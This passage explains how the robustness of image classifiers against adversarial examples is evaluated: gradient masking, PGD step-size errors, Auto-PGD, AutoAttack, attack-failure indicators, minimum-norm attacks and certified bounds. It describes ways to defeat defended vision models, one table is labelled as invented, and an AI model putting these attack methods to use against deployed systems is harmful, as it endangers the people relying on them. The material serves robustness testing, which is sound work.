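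BPDA, described earlier, deals with shattered gradients, and EOT deals with stochastic ones. For long calculations, the attack uses a change of variable, x = h(z), and searches over z instead of the image x. The function h produces only images that the defence's processing leaves unchanged, so the attack doesn't have to differentiate through that processing.

A gradient can also exist but point in a useless direction. The defence k-winners-take-all keeps only the k largest activations in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input can alter which activations survive, so the loss jumps up and down as the image changes. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for an attack library, demonstrates this on five CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. Standard PGD fooled the model on none of them. When the software returned the best point it had visited instead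 of the last one, PGD succeeded on two. Averaging the estimated gradient over 300 nearby points raised this to four. Five images is a small sample, but Pintor and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy on 100 images, from 67% to 9%.

An attack that uses no gradients can expose a failed search. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a good gradient attack should succeed at least as often. On a k-winners-take-all network, Croce and Hein's gradient attacks left accuracy between 32.34% and 79.28%, where 79.28% is the accuracy on clean images. Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that help, lowered it to 20.44%. Carlini and colleagues recommend making this comparison image by image, because an average can hide images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeded.

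The opposite result is weaker evidence. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) tested classifiers that compare each input with stored examples, using SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's scores at random nearby points. SPSA did worse than PGD on all but one type of model, and the paper concludes that the others have no gradient masking. But it estimated most gradients from only 16 samples, on images with 784 values. Carlini and colleagues note that black-box attacks can need over 100,000 queries, so SPSA might have done worse even if the gradients had been masked.

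### Too few steps and steps of the wrong size

Ten steps of 0.5/255 can move a pixel value by at most 5/255, so an attack with these settings cannot use the full budget of 8/255. Even with longer steps, the attack may stop while the loss is still rising. Pintor and colleagues re-examined an ensemble defence that had 48% accuracy against ten steps of PGD. With 100 steps, its accuracy fell to zero.

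Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of attack steps and checking whether the success rate rises. They say white-box attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and steps of 1/255 usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they cite a case that needed a million.

Some attacks take steps proportional to the gradient instead of using its signs or dividing by its length, so they hardly change the image when the gradient is tiny. This error made two of the defences that Pintor and colleagues tested look more robust than they were. Correcting it and adding more steps reduced one defence's accuracy under attack from 77% to 1%, and a similar repair with a better-chosen loss reduced the other's from 75% to 3%.

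Steps that are too large can instead jump over the adversarial region. In the earlier example of a curved margin, a change of size ε along the initial gradient leaves a margin of 0.5 − 30.72ε + 400ε². A single step of 8/255 lowers the margin to −0.07, so the model is wrong, but a single step of 16/255 leaves it at +0.15, so the model is still right. An attack with small steps would have stopped near the lowest margin, at about 9.8/255.

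A one-step attack that succeeds less often at a larger budget is probably overshooting. If a one-step attack succeeds more often than PGD, PGD's iterative search is probably stuck.

Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD adjusts the step size during the search. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising, it halves the step size and returns to the point with the highest loss. Across 43 defended models, average accuracy under attack with the cross-entropy loss was 54.84% for the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% for Auto-PGD. With the DLR loss, it was 50.47% and 48.53%. The choice of loss therefore mattered more than the step size for these models, although a badly chosen step size can make an attack on a particular model fail.

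### From obfuscated gradients to standard tests

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partly. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

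Pintor and colleagues cite 13 defences whose evaluations overstated their robustness even after Carlini and colleagues published their checklist in 2019. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, which requires no tuning. It combines two versions of Auto-PGD with Square Attack and FAB, an attack that looks for short perturbations, and it counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. They ran it on 49 models without random components. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13.

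Pintor and colleagues instead look for the cause of a failure. They define six indicators that software can check automatically.

| Problem | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its calculation fails | Substitute a differentiable approximation |
| Noisy loss | The loss varies by 10% or more within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Average the gradient over nearby points |
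| Lost success | An earlier point fooled the model but the final one does not | Return the best point |
| Early stop | The last ten steps bring at least 1% of the total improvement | Use more or larger steps |
| Wrong model | The attack fools a simplified copy but not the defended model | Include every part of the defence |
| Stuck search | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

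"Indicators of Attack Failure" reports that the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries could find a successful adversarial example during the search but return a later, unsuccessful one. The paper also re-tested a defence that compresses images with JPEG, which had passed its original test because the attack ignored the compression. When the attack was corrected to account for it, the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 74% to 1%.

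Pintor and colleagues also tested six newer defences with two versions of Auto-PGD. For every defence, the attack failed on at least two of ten images even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. They call the published robustness figures for these defences unreliable. The failures show that the search was faulty, but not that adversarial examples exist within 8/255. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that a clean result on all six indicators doesn't show that a ball is empty either, because the attack may have failed for a reason that no indicator covers.

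The problem persists. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, finds no single procedure that handles ordinary classifiers, randomised models, models that combine text and images, and AI agents. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes the same mistake in privacy research, where some defences against attacks that try to reconstruct a model's training data appeared to work because they had disrupted the attack's optimisation.

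### Reading success against the budget

A success rate at one budget can mislead because an attack may work well at that budget and badly at others, as Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators*. Plotting success against ε gives more information. The curve should never fall, since each ball contains all the smaller ones, and it should approach 100% once the ball is large enough to contain clear images of other classes. The attacker can already defeat most correct answers at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, by the grey-image argument.

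In *BlackboxBench* (2023), the success rate of an attack that uses only the model's scores rises with the perturbation budget, as expected, from 27% at 1/255 to 100% at 32/255.

In this example with invented figures, an attacker runs PGD against models A and B on 100 images that both classify correctly, then attacks B again with a different loss.

| ℓ∞ budget | Model A | Model B | Model B, new loss |
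|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| 4/255 | 28% | 4% | 70% |
| 8/255 | 71% | 9% | 96% |
| 32/255 | 99% | 12% | 100% |
| 128/255 | 100% | 11% | 100% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 12% | 100% |

At 1/255, the two models look equally robust in the first test. At 255/255, the ball contains every possible image, including many that B assigns to other classes, so all 88 failures on B at that budget must be failures of the search. The small drop between 32/255 and 128/255 also suggests that the search is failing. Because the attack misses adversarial examples even in the largest possible ball, B's 0% at 1/255 is almost no evidence about whether the smallest ball contains any.

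A's 0% is more credible, though still not a proof. With the new loss, B turns out to be the weaker model. If the new attack had also failed on every image at 1/255 and then reached 100% success at larger budgets, B's result would have been as credible as A's.

A real plateau appears in *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025), which tested attacks designed to change as few input values as possible. The table shows the results for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. BB is an older attack that moves along the decision boundary towards the original image.

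| Attack | Success with 24 values | Success with 50 values | Success without a limit | Median number of values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BB, standard start | 13.3% | 14.2% | 14.7% | – |
| FMN | 48.9% | 74.7% | 100% | 26 |
| BB, started from a misclassified image | 66.0% | 90.6% | 100% | 16 |
| σ-zero | 76.5% | 95.4% | 100% | 11 |

These rates include images that the network misclassified before the attack, which Croce and Hein put at about 10% for this network. With its standard start, BB therefore added less than five percentage points to that figure, even when it could change every value. It often failed to find a starting point and stopped early. With a better start, it succeeded on every image.

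A curve of success rate against budget can also be flat near 100%. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, attacked seven networks on four sets of medical images. White-box attacks on the three vision transformers had an average success rate of at least 99.5% on every set. Across all attacks on the transformers, success had almost no correlation with the ℓ2 length of the perturbation (0.01), although the budget ranged from 2/255 to 32/255. The researchers used networks trained on ordinary photographs and did not retrain them on the medical images. They also counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success, so the rate may consist largely of errors that the networks would have made anyway. Including ε = 0 in the curve would have shown how often the networks were wrong without an attack.

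### Between the certificate and the attack

For a single image, the smallest budget at which an attack can succeed lies between the largest certified radius and the size of the smallest successful perturbation found. Suppose a certificate covers an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, and the best attack has found an adversarial example at a distance of 0.8. Every attack with a budget of 0.2 will fail, but an attack with a budget of 0.9 can succeed because the example at 0.8 is within reach.

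At a budget of 0.5, it is unknown whether the ball contains an adversarial example. If several well-tuned attacks of different kinds fail at 0.5, that is some evidence that the ball is empty. The certificate's failure to reach 0.5 is much weaker evidence that the ball contains an adversarial example, because many certificates stop well short of the true threshold. A better attack can lower the upper end of the bracket, and a better certificate can raise the lower end. If the lower end ever exceeds the upper end, one of them is wrong or they refer to different models. For example, a randomised-smoothing certificate covers the base network's vote over noisy copies of the input, not the base network alone.

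An attack and a verifier can also bracket the robust accuracy on a whole test set. Croce and Hein attacked an MNIST network trained for provable robustness at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. AutoAttack left it 93.96% accurate, and a verifier had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, so only 64 of the 10,000 test digits remained undecided. The best single gradient attack had left the network 94.88% accurate, which would have left 156 digits undecided. The other attacks found adversarial examples that the gradient attack had missed for 92 of those digits.

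Without a certificate, the lower bound on robust accuracy is zero, so the attacks on RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 network show only that its robust accuracy is between 0% and 73.71%.

### Better searches find smaller perturbations

Each run of PGD gives one point on the curve. A minimum-norm attack searches for the shortest successful perturbation for each image, and sorting these lengths gives the whole curve. The lengths are still only upper bounds on the true minimums, and a later attack may find much shorter perturbations. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) attacked an MNIST network trained with PGD and found a median ℓ2 perturbation of 1.15, compared with 3.24 for an earlier attack. At a budget of 2, the newer attack therefore succeeds on more than half of the images and the earlier one on fewer than half.

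The σ-zero attack made a similar improvement for ℓ0 perturbations. The number of changed values has no useful gradient, so the attack replaces it with the sum of δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + 0.001) over all values. A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, and a change of 0.001 adds only 0.001. After each step, the attack resets changes below a cutoff to zero, raising the cutoff while the model is wrong and lowering it while the model is right.

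σ-zero reduced the median number of changed values from 52 to 32 on the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the main comparison, relative to FMN, the best of the earlier fast attacks. On ImageNet, the largest absolute reduction was from 58 to 23. In the table above, with a budget of 24 changed values, σ-zero succeeded on 76.5% of images and FMN on 48.9%. FMN therefore failed to find an adversarial example that existed within that budget on at least 27.6% of the images.

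To compare attacks over the whole curve, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, each with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model. For each image they took the shortest perturbation found by any attack, and they used these to draw the best known curve of accuracy against budget. An attack's optimality score depends on the area under its own curve:

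optimality = (ρε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρε₀ − area for the best known curve).

ρ is the accuracy on clean images, and ε₀ is the budget at which the best known curve reaches zero. If ρ = 0.9, ε₀ = 1 and the two areas are 0.45 and 0.30, the score is 0.45/0.60, or 75%.

On CIFAR-10, σ-zero scored 98.4% under ℓ0, and a version of Auto-PGD scored 97.6% under ℓ∞. The fast gradient sign method scored 62.9% under ℓ∞. For 2.4% of images, it failed at every budget tried, as expected of an attack that can overshoot. No attack scored 100%, so each one missed shorter perturbations that another had found. The score measures only how close an attack comes to the best known attack, whose perturbations may still be far from the true minimum.

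Different implementations of the same attack can give very different results. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, Auto-PGD scored 97% in one library and 39.1% in its original code. The library used the DLR loss and the original code used cross-entropy loss, which probably explains much of the gap. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, the score fell from 90.9% to about 26% in another library. That library restarted the search five times, which used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets.

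Minimum-norm attacks are a poor test when the attacker can't see inside the model. The attacker then prepares the image on a source model and hopes it also fools the target. A minimum-norm example lies just across the source model's decision boundary, and the target's boundary is usually somewhere else. *HORNET* (Wu, Cinà and colleagues, 2025) tested six such attacks. All six fooled the source model on every image, but none fooled any of four other CIFAR-10 models more than 5.6% of the time.

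HORNET runs an ordinary fixed-budget attack on the source model and tests the result on the target. It doubles the budget until the target makes a mistake, then narrows the range to find the smallest budget that works. With PGD, this raised the average success rate on the four targets to 98.10%, from 75.15% with an earlier method that tried budgets up to 0.3 in steps of 0.02. Part of this gain may come from budgets above 0.3, which may be large enough to make the true label of a CIFAR-10 image unrecognisable.
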